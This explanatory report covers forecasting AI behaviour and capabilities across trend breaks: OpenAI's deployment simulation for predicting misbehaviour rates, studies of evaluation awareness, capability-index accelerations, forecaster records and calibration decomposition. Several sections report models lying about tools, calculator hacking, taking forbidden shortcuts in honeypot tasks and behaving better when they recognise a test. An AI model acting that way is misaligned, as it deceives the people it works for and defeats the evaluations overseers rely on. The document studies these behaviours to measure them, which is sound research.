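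Developers can check part of the environment error before a release by having the current model replay its own conversations. For GPT-5.2, the simulation gave a harassment rate of 37.6, well below the observed 56.0, so the forecast of 36.5 for GPT-5.4 was likely to be too low. Developers could correct for this by scaling the last observed rate by the simulated change, which gives 56.0 × 36.5 / 37.6 ≈ 54, much closer to the actual 63.4. For non-violent crime, though, the same correction would have worsened the forecast, lowering it from 12.0 to 8.0 when the observed rate was 11.4.

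Failure rates also change while a single model is in use. In the median category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, but the categories with the largest variation changed more between models. Most categories therefore didn't have much of a regime change when OpenAI released a new model, but a few did. Some of the weekly variation may come from OpenAI's adjustments, such as new standing instructions for the model. The researchers think using only the most recent conversations might improve the forecasts.

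Realistic environments are hardest to build for agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls in one task. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another language model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 records of its employees' work with a coding agent. When a judge model compared real and simulated runs, it initially labelled the simulated run as real 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the simulator had access to the original conversation, the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. The judge's results don't prove that the predicted failure rates are accurate, but when GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks, its misbehaviour rates were close to the real ones.

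### Rare failures and public conversations

OpenAI expects the method to measure failure rates down to about 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain one failure on average, but about 37% of such samples would contain none. By the rule of three, a failure has to occur about once in 67,000 messages for a sample of that size to have a 95% chance of containing at least one. Williams and colleagues suggest an approach like importance sampling for measuring rarer failures.

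Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes more cases than measuring a known one. The researchers assumed that their audit would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. Allowing for up to ten new kinds, they could then rule out any with a rate above about 0.003%, or 1 in 35,000. They found none. The assumption is hard to verify. The main evidence is that the audit, run in retrospect, would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that behaviour was relatively common.

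Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private data, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

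*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that the errors were concentrated in six categories related to agents, such as lying about tools. WildChat has few conversations of that kind. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. The paper reports that errors in the six categories were about 37 times larger than in the rest. That figure is hard to reconcile with its average error of 3.6 times across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, because an error expressed as a ratio can't be below one. A few rates close to zero may have inflated the 37-fold figure. The difference was also significant by a measure based on log loss, so its direction is more credible than its size.

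The same study ranked models from several companies by how often they misbehaved on WildChat prompts. For 11 of them, the ranking almost matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations (the rank correlation was 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is right. A model's behavior in ordinary conversations may reflect its safety more generally, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common failures, such as inventing facts, and be a poor measure of the rare and serious ones that Petri was built to find.

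### Models that recognise tests

Moving from testing to real use can itself be a regime change if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, 2026), a study for the evaluation group METR, used AI agents to investigate 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of ability. Recent models were increasingly able to distinguish the two kinds, often because the environment looked fake or the task looked like a *honeypot*, a trap that tempts a model to misbehave.

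Replayed conversations are much harder to recognise as tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also measured how often the model mentioned testing or oversight in its reasoning without being asked.

| | Conventional tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 classifies the record as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
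| Its reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Its reasoning considers oversight | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same as for real ones. The other two rates for simulated conversations were also within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. The conventional tests were often recognizable from their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". The last two rows only include awareness that the model wrote in its reasoning, so they would miss any that it left out.

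A model's recognition of a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence that it does is mixed. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more. This suggests that ordinary tests had made the model look safer than it was, although suppressing the features could also have affected its behaviour in other ways.

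Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real tasks. All six did worse in the tests, so a test can also make a model look less safe than it is. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose improved or worsened its results considerably, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The gap was largest in models that often guessed the purpose wrongly.

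The effect can change from one release to the next. In a quick experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a honeypot task with and without an opening line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Share of runs in which the model took a forbidden shortcut | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 57% | 34% |
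| With the line | 53% | 7% |

When the test was obviously a test, the newer model cheated about an eighth as often as the older one. Without the line, it cheated about 60% as often. Peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single task, but it shows how a change in test recognition could be mistaken for an improvement in behaviour.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the audit's failure rates for the effect. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI is starting to track the gap between tests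 and real use directly, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) includes deployment simulation among the company's methods.

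## Forecasts of AI progress when the trend breaks

OpenAI used its simulation to predict one release ahead, but people often forecast AI progress years ahead. Most of these forecasts come from fitting a trend line to past scores and reading off its value at a later date. This can work for years while the pace of progress stays the same. When the pace changes, the forecasts have large errors close together, but the accurate years before them keep the average error low.

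The research group Epoch AI publishes the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Of 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 set a new record, and Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that meet at a break to those 17. The best fit puts the break on 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and by 15.5 points per year after it.

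If a forecaster had extended the old line from the break, the forecast for two years later would have been too low by

(15.46 − 8.34) × 2 ≈ 14.2 points.

The actual scores are consistent with this. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, GPT-4 Turbo, which held the record in April 2024, has 127.6 points. At the old pace, the record would have reached 144.3 two years later, but by then GPT-5.4 Pro had raised it to 158.6. That 14.3-point difference is about as large as the gap between GPT-4o and o1, one of OpenAI's first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering.

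### How a good record survives a break

Suppose a forecaster predicts the index one year ahead, four times a year for ten years, always assuming that next year's gain will equal last year's. The index has no noise, and its pace changes once, halfway through, by 7.1 points a year, as in Epoch's fit.

| When the forecaster makes the forecast | Error in points |
|---|---|
| 9 months before the break | 1.8 |
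| 6 months before | 3.6 |
| 3 months before | 5.3 |
| At the break | 7.1 |
| 3 months after | 5.3 |
| 6 months after | 3.6 |
| 9 months after | 1.8 |
| The other 33 forecasts | 0 |

The average error is 0.71 points, a tenth of the largest, and all of the error comes from seven of the 40 forecasts. Comparing the trend forecast with the persistence baseline, which predicts no change, doesn't reveal the problem either, because the baseline does worse at the break. It misses by 15.5 points, while the trend forecast misses by 7.1.

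Short forecasts give even less warning. If the forecaster predicted one month ahead from the previous month's gain, only one forecast in ten years would be wrong, by 0.6 points. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-5.4 Pro's score runs from 156.1 to 161.2, so nobody could tell an error of 0.6 from noise. A forecaster with an excellent monthly record may therefore have no record on the question that matters for a two-year plan.

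### Testing for acceleration

Two connected lines will always fit past data at least as well as one, so Epoch penalised the extra parameters. The two-line model still scored better in 80% to 90% of 2,000 resampled datasets, depending on the penalty. The size of the change is less certain, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up. The 90% interval for the date of the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch also didn't compare the two lines with a smooth exponential curve.

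A later report, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), used a harder test, which scored each curve on data it had not yet seen. The researchers compared eight curves:

- one straight line
- separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models
- a line that may have one break
- five curves that bend upwards, from a gentle logarithmic one to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

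The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff, predicted the scores that came later, and calculated the root mean square error. Then they added the next data point and repeated the process. The main comparison used predictions up to six months ahead.

They did this for four measures of ability. Three showed strong evidence of acceleration: the Epoch index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and METR's *time horizon*, which measures how long a task an AI agent can complete. Across these three, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

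The fourth measure came from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch suggests that WeirdML differs because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. Epoch warns that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

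#### Why the test cannot fix a growth rate

Several of the upward-bending curves predicted almost as well as the best one, so Epoch doesn't give a precise growth rate. Curves that are close together over six months can be far apart later. Suppose one curve rises by a steady 14 points a year, and another starts at the same rate but speeds up by 20% a year. After six months they have gained 7.0 and 7.3 points, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in a single model's score. After three years they have gained 42 and 56 points. The data can't rule out either curve, but a long-range forecast depends on which one is right.

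The test also provides little evidence about whether anyone could have predicted the break. The earliest cutoff for the Epoch index was June 2024, three months before the first reasoning models, so nearly all the forecasts began after the change. Fitting the winning curve requires knowing which models are reasoning models, and a forecaster in early 2024 had no reasoning models to fit a line to.

Epoch's September 2026 update puts progress at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. The older figures of 15.5 and 8.3 came from different data and a different statistical model, which used connected lines and so couldn't represent a sudden jump. In the newer fit, reasoning models started about 4.7 points above the old trend in September 2024. That jump may be why the older fit put the break five months before the first reasoning model came out.

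### How forecasters did

Human forecasters can use information that a fitted curve leaves out, such as news of an upcoming model. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reported the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The starting scores below include those of OpenAI's o3, which were released around the time of the survey.

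| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks and 20 points too low on Cybench. Over the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the average miss was about 10 points, and Cybench accounted for about half of the total error. Epoch described the OSWorld forecast as fairly close, but a later correction raised the outcome from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the miss to 12.6 points.

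The written explanations suggest two reasons for the Cybench miss. Some forecasters relied on how hard the benchmark seemed instead of extending its trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores that might draw attention to their models' hacking abilities. So at least part of the error came from a wrong guess about what companies would report.

The forecasts of real-world effects were worse. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the outcome was $30.4 billion. The survey had given people an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but this explains only part of the gap. The more optimistic forecasters expected revenue to triple, which would have given only $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion. Forecasters overestimated public concern. Their median forecast was that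 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

These forecasters were mostly early in their careers, expected rapid progress and followed AI closely, so their accuracy may not carry over to other groups. Benchmarks were also fairly easy to forecast from trends that year, because the break had already happened, forecasters had seen o3's scores, and the Epoch index then rose along a nearly straight line. Good benchmark forecasts also don't guarantee good forecasts of usefulness. METR's *Notes* report that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written solutions that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests.

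In an earlier tournament, held in 2022 before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts that spanned the break in the trend. The forecasters were subject experts and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in past forecasting contests. One question was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. According to the institute's follow-up report, superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. On three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes probabilities between 7% and 20%, while the experts gave them 21% to 44%.

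Those four results all depend on the same surprise, faster progress in language models, so they are weaker evidence than four independent misses. Assigning 2.3% to something that then happens doesn't prove that a forecaster is bad, since events with that probability should sometimes happen. The consistent direction of the errors is more informative. Forecasters who developed their skill on questions about politics and economics gave too little weight to the possibility that AI progress would change pace, and this weakness was not visible in their strong records elsewhere.

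### Are the breaks real?

A sudden change in a score can come from how people measure ability. The best-known dispute about this concerns *emergent abilities*, which Jason Wei and colleagues described in 2022 as abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. On some tasks, accuracy stayed near zero as models grew and then rose steeply. If abilities emerge this way, a trend fitted to small models cannot predict what large ones will do.

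Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that all-or-nothing scoring could create these jumps. If a model must get all 20 tokens of an answer right, and gets each one right independently with probability p, its expected score is p²⁰.

| Accuracy on each token | Share of answers entirely right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

When a scoring rule gives no partial credit, a model's published score can appear to jump even though its accuracy per token is improving steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on one large benchmark appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. When they gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the improvement became smooth.

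This explains many of the jumps but probably not all of them. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that even with smoother scoring, models stayed at chance on some tasks until their general ability to predict text passed a threshold. A jump created by the scoring rule can still matter in practice, because a program with one wrong token may not run at all. Its user therefore cares about the 1% and the 82%. The reply is most useful to forecasters, who can predict the smooth quantity and then convert it into the score that people care about.

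#### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's time horizon depends on a similar choice. METR records how long skilled people take to do each task, then fits a curve for the probability that an agent succeeds on a task of length t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β = 1.

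β sometimes changes from model to model, and when it does, the 50% and 80% horizons grow at different rates, so the choice of horizon affects the trend. METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 were 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 11. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released the same month, they were 162 and 32 minutes, a ratio of about 5. Claude was well ahead at 50% but slightly behind at 80%. A forecaster who follows only the 50% horizon could see a large gain in ability when the length of task that people can safely delegate has hardly changed.

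The uncertainty is also large. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 109 to 1,225 minutes because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Growth in the 50% horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024, according to Epoch's two-line method. If that speedup cut the doubling time from seven months to five, a two-year forecast at the old pace would be too low by a factor of about 2.6.

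The horizon and the Epoch index both sped up in 2024, which is some evidence of a real change. But both rely heavily on programming tasks, so they could share a bias. The index also has no natural unit. A gain from 130 to 140 may not represent the same increase in ability as a gain from 140 to 150, and stretching the scale unevenly could turn the two lines into one.

#### One break or several?

An industry-wide record combines results from companies whose pace of progress may change at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 break came from OpenAI, whose models began improving faster, overtook the others and set the record. Anthropic's models had a similar break in late 2025, when their pace of improvement about doubled, and then took the lead. On this account, each company sped up once, perhaps because each began large-scale training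 of reasoning models, and the pace of progress has not doubled twice.

Epoch's scores are roughly consistent with this. The score of Anthropic's best model rose by about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. These rates use only the first and last models in each period, so a single strong release could account for much of the difference.

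The competing explanation is that AI has begun to speed up AI research, which would make further acceleration more likely. METR examined this inside Anthropic, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

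In *dprkay's Shortform*, an outsider (dprkay, 2026) redrew the graph METR was able to publish of Anthropic's own capability index. The points were also quite consistent with a jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. After a one-off jump, forecasts from the old trend would be too low by a constant amount, but after a change of pace their error would keep growing. A few more releases would help to tell the two apart.

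The choice of index matters too. Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 on Epoch's index and 169.9 on Anthropic's version. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, and that high-end mathematics has more influence on Epoch's.

### The break in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published a measure that doesn't depend on benchmarks. *Pretraining* is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before developers train it to follow instructions and solve problems. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, a tester looks up the probability that the model gave to each actual next token, takes the negative logarithm and averages the results:

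loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(next token).

A lower loss is better. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 corresponds to a typical probability of about 40% for the correct token, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 corresponds to about 47%. OpenAI measured all its models on the same text from its own code.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A forecast that extended the old line past February would have been off by about 0.10 by November, more than the total fall along the old line since 2022.

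Part of the change could come from the measurement. Zvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. But that change came in 2024, so it can't explain a break in 2026. Zvi also reports that OpenAI admits the test text is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, though Zvi thinks an artefact is unlikely.

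The measurements may also be correct and have a more mundane explanation. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the slow years were the anomaly, and the loss should fall more slowly once the company has caught up. If AI is instead speeding up the research, the fast pace could continue or increase. Both explanations fit the few available data points but lead to very different forecasts for 2027.

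*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December, includes Anthropic's own loss curve, which offers a partial check on the sevenfold speed-up at OpenAI. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026 and 0.225 in November, according to the values listed in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The rate of decline roughly doubled, from about 0.020 a year to about 0.043. The companies used different texts, so their loss levels aren't comparable, but their changes in pace are. Anthropic's smaller change makes a sevenfold speed-up look specific to OpenAI.

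Loss is also an unreliable guide to what a finished model can do. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that it leaves out *reinforcement learning*, the later stage that rewards models for good answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives GPT-4o and o3 capability scores of 127 and 149, although the two models had about the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored 137. A forecaster who relied on loss alone would have missed the 2024 break.

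In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much AI progress does not show up in loss. Among open-weight reasoning models, the Epoch index at a fixed loss rose about half as fast as the record for such models (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models. In the opposite case, 机器之心 reports that METR found no speed-up in the Epoch index to match the one in OpenAI's loss.

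### Allowing for a break in a forecast

Most published intervals assume that the current trend will continue. Epoch's 90% interval for the next record-setting model was 8.0 points wide for June 2026, when its data ended, and 10.1 points wide for the end of December. The interval allows for uncertainty about the trend line and scatter around it, but not for a new break in the trend.

In September 2024, o1-mini, the first model of the new regime, scored 136.6. This was just inside the 90% interval that Epoch later drew around the older trend for non-reasoning models, so the score looked like chance variation. Three months later, o1 scored 142.7, about 3.5 points above the top of the interval.

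A forecaster can instead state a separate probability of a break. The two-year forecast from April 2024 has a central estimate of 144.3, with an illustrative 90% interval of 4 points either side. The forecaster could add a 10% chance that the pace doubles immediately, which would bring the index to about 161.

| | No break allowed for | 10% chance of a break |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 144.3 | 144.6 |
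| Bottom of the 90% interval | 140.3 | 140.4 |
| Top of the 90% interval | 148.3 | 161.0 |

The median hardly moves, but the interval now includes the actual 158.6. It is also two and a half times as wide, which will look needlessly vague in the nine cases out of ten without a break. Giving the two scenarios and their probabilities is clearer than giving a single interval, because values around 153 are much less likely than values near 144 or 161. If the chance of a break were only 4%, the top of the interval would rise only to about 150, and a reader who saw just the interval couldn't tell that the forecaster had considered a break.

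Forecasters have little data for estimating the probability of a break. One break in about four years of index data is consistent with anything from one break in 80 years to more than one a year. People also chose to study this period partly because progress seemed to speed up. Records from other technologies, planned changes in training and the opinions of people inside AI companies can help, but the estimate will remain a judgement. Stating an estimate is still better than implicitly assuming zero, and others can check it against outcomes over many forecasts.

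Forecasters can also report their errors separately for the periods before and after a break, and for each forecast length. In the example with 40 forecasts, the average error is 0.71 points overall, but zero for 33 of the forecasts and 4.1 points for the seven around the break. It helps to define the break by an outside event, such as the release of the first reasoning models, because a forecaster who can choose the date could pick the one that makes the record look best. Epoch's two-line fit, for example, tried 5,000 possible dates.

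## Pooled calibration and the errors it conceals

One outcome can't show whether "a 10% chance of a break" was a good forecast, so researchers check many forecasts together. As a formula, calibration means that for every stated probability s,

P(event happens | forecast = s) = s.

Few forecasts share the same probability, so people usually group similar ones into bins. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. It rained after eight of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53% of the time. The forecaster's probabilities may have been slightly too low, but with so few forecasts the difference could easily be chance.

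Forecasts can be calibrated without being useful. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The *Brier score* reflects both calibration and how well the forecasts distinguish wet days from dry ones. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, which are coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Glenn Brier's original 1950 version adds the squared errors for both possible outcomes, which doubles these numbers.) The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

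### Three parts of the Brier score

Let Y be the outcome and S the stated probability. Two more quantities are needed to find out where the error comes from. C is how often the event happens across all the cases that received the same forecast. Q is the true probability of each individual case, given the facts available to the forecaster. Then

S − Y = (S − C) + (C − Q) + (Q − Y).

Squaring this and averaging over all cases gives three squared terms and three cross terms. The cross terms average to zero, because outcomes average out to Q among cases with the same facts, and Q averages out to C among cases with the same forecast. That leaves

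E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)],

or Brier score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss.

*Calibration loss* comes from stated probabilities that don't match the observed frequencies. *Grouping loss* comes from giving the same forecast to cases with different true probabilities, even if that forecast is calibrated. *Irreducible loss* comes from randomness in the outcomes and remains even when the forecaster knows every true probability.

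Meelis Kull and Peter Flach described this split in 2015 for proper scoring rules in general. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, derive it from a broader rule that compares any two levels of information where one contains the other. In their example, half of all events have a 90% chance of happening, the other half have a 10% chance, and a forecaster always says 50%. Half of the events happen, so the calibration loss is zero. Every forecast is 0.4 away from the true probability, so the grouping loss is 0.4² = 0.16. The irreducible loss is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the total is 0.25.

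Meteorologists often use an older split, which Allan Murphy published in 1973:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is calibration loss, so despite its name a lower value is better. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the overall frequency of the event. Resolution is E[(C − b)²], which measures how widely the observed frequencies for different forecasts spread around b. Uncertainty minus resolution equals grouping loss plus irreducible loss, so Murphy's split doesn't show how much of the remaining error a better forecaster could have avoided. The table compares the example above with a forecaster who says 50% for fair coins.

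| Forecaster always says 50% | True chances of 90% and 10% | Fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability (calibration loss) | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Grouping loss | 0.16 | 0 |
| Irreducible loss | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Murphy's three numbers are identical in the two columns, even though the coin forecaster is doing as well as anyone could and the other could do better. Low resolution is still a useful warning sign. The Princeton study found that AI agents' calibration had improved more than their ability to tell their successes from their failures.

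### A calibrated record with a break inside it

Suppose a forecaster answers 1,000 questions about whether something will change and says 5% every time. The true chance of a change is 2% for the 950 questions that fall in quiet conditions and 62% for the 50 that fall in a break.

| | Quiet | Break | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Expected changes | 19 | 31 | 50 |
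| Grouping loss | 0.0009 | 0.0162 | 0.0171 |
| Irreducible loss | 0.0186 | 0.0118 | 0.0304 |
| Brier score | 0.0195 | 0.0280 | 0.0475 |

(The losses for each group are its contributions to the overall average.)

Fifty changes in 1,000 questions is exactly 5%, so pooled calibration is perfect. The Brier score of 0.0475 is much better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, but mostly because changes are rare. The persistence baseline, which here always says 0%, would score 0.05.

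Under squared error, the 50 break questions contain 95% of the grouping loss. The forecasts are 3 points too high on 950 questions and 57 points too low on 50, and these errors must cancel because the forecasts are calibrated overall (950 × 3 = 50 × 57). Squaring the errors gives far more weight to the few large ones. Whenever two groups share one calibrated forecast, the rarer group's share of the squared-error grouping loss equals the more common group's share of the cases. With log loss, the break questions would account for about 84%.

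Grouping loss becomes calibration loss when the mix of questions changes. If break questions grew from 5% to 20% of the total, events forecast at 5% would happen 14% of the time. The forecaster would no longer be perfectly calibrated, even though neither the forecaster's habits nor the true chances within each group had changed.

Whether the forecaster deserves blame depends on what they could have known. If nothing known at the time distinguished the 50 break questions from the rest, the best possible forecast was 5% for all of them, and the 0.0171 belongs in the irreducible loss. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give a version of the split with a fourth term for such cases, where true chances vary in ways the available facts don't reveal. Better judgement can reduce grouping loss, but only better data can reduce this fourth term. For someone who relied on the forecasts during the break,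 the error is equally large either way.

### Why recalibration doesn't help

Developers often correct a model's stated probabilities after training. They compare its forecasts with outcomes on a separate set of cases and replace each stated probability with a better one, for example changing every 90% to 80%. This *recalibration* can remove calibration loss, but it treats all cases with the same forecast alike. In the 1,000-forecast example, it would have to change every forecast by the same amount, and 5% is already the best single number. Raising them all to 10% would help during the break but worsen the overall Brier score from 0.0475 to 0.05. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that, in general, no function of the stated probability alone can improve on replacing it with the observed frequency.

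To reduce grouping loss, a forecaster needs information that separates the cases. One who could recognise the break would forecast 2% for quiet questions and 62% for those in the break, and score 0.0304. Suppose instead that the forecaster has only a warning sign that appears on 100 questions, all 50 in the break and 50 quiet ones. Changes then follow 32% of the warnings and 2% of the other questions. Forecasting those two numbers would score 0.0394 and remove nearly half of the grouping loss, even though half of the warnings were false alarms.

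### Estimating grouping loss

Each event either happens or doesn't, so nobody can observe its true probability. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) shows how to estimate a lower bound on grouping loss without it. The method divides cases with the same forecast into regions of similar cases and compares how often the event happens in each region. Suppose a calibrated model gives many cases a 70% probability, and the event happens in 60% of one half and 80% of the other. Each half is 10 points from the average, so the grouping loss is at least 0.1² = 0.01. It could be larger, because true probabilities can also vary within each half.

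The simple calculation overstates the loss in several ways. Frequencies in small regions differ by chance. If 1,000 questions all had a true probability of 5% and we divided them into 50 regions of 20, the calculation would give a grouping loss of about 0.0023 when the true value is zero. Perez-Lebel and colleagues subtract an estimate of this noise. They also correct for binning, since putting forecasts of 55% and 95% in the same bin treats them as the same forecast. They use half of the data to choose the regions and the other half to measure the frequencies, so that chance patterns in the first half don't inflate the estimate.

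The bound can be very loose for a rare regime. Suppose the 1,000 questions above were split into two halves, with all 50 break questions in one half. Changes would follow 8% of the questions in that half and 2% in the other, and the estimated grouping loss would be 0.0009, about 5% of the true value. Smaller regions give a tighter bound if the search can find the right ones. Perez-Lebel and colleagues suggest about a dozen cases per region, but setting aside half of the data to choose the regions would leave only about 25 break questions to measure.

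The researchers applied the method to 15 image-recognition models trained on ordinary photographs. On similar photographs, they found little or no grouping loss. On a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions, they found substantial grouping loss in most of the models, and it remained after recalibration. After recalibration, one model, ConvNeXt Tiny, was well calibrated overall but strongly overconfident on some images and underconfident on others. After looking at the images, the researchers thought the two groups differed in realism or type of rendition.

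A language model, BART, gave a similar result when it sorted questions by topic. It showed clear grouping loss on five topics it hadn't seen in training and no evidence of it on the five it had. These models are old and small by current standards, but the pattern matches what Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found in newer language models, whose calibration often varied with the type of input. A developer who checks grouping loss only on familiar data could therefore find none and still have a problem after a regime change.

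### Calibration within many groups

A stricter standard requires calibration within particular groups of cases as well as overall. *Multicalibration*, which Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires calibration in every group in a large collection of groups, which can overlap. A forecasting question might belong to the groups "economics", "resolves within a month" and "asked after a surprise announcement". To achieve this, an algorithm looks for a group in which some forecasts don't match the observed frequency, adjusts those forecasts, and repeats until the remaining gaps are small.

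If one of the groups in the earlier example were "asked during a break", a forecaster who said 5% throughout would fail the test, because a change followed 62% of those questions. But an algorithm must be able to tell from the available facts which cases belong to a group. Multicalibration doesn't help with a break that doesn't correspond to any of the groups.

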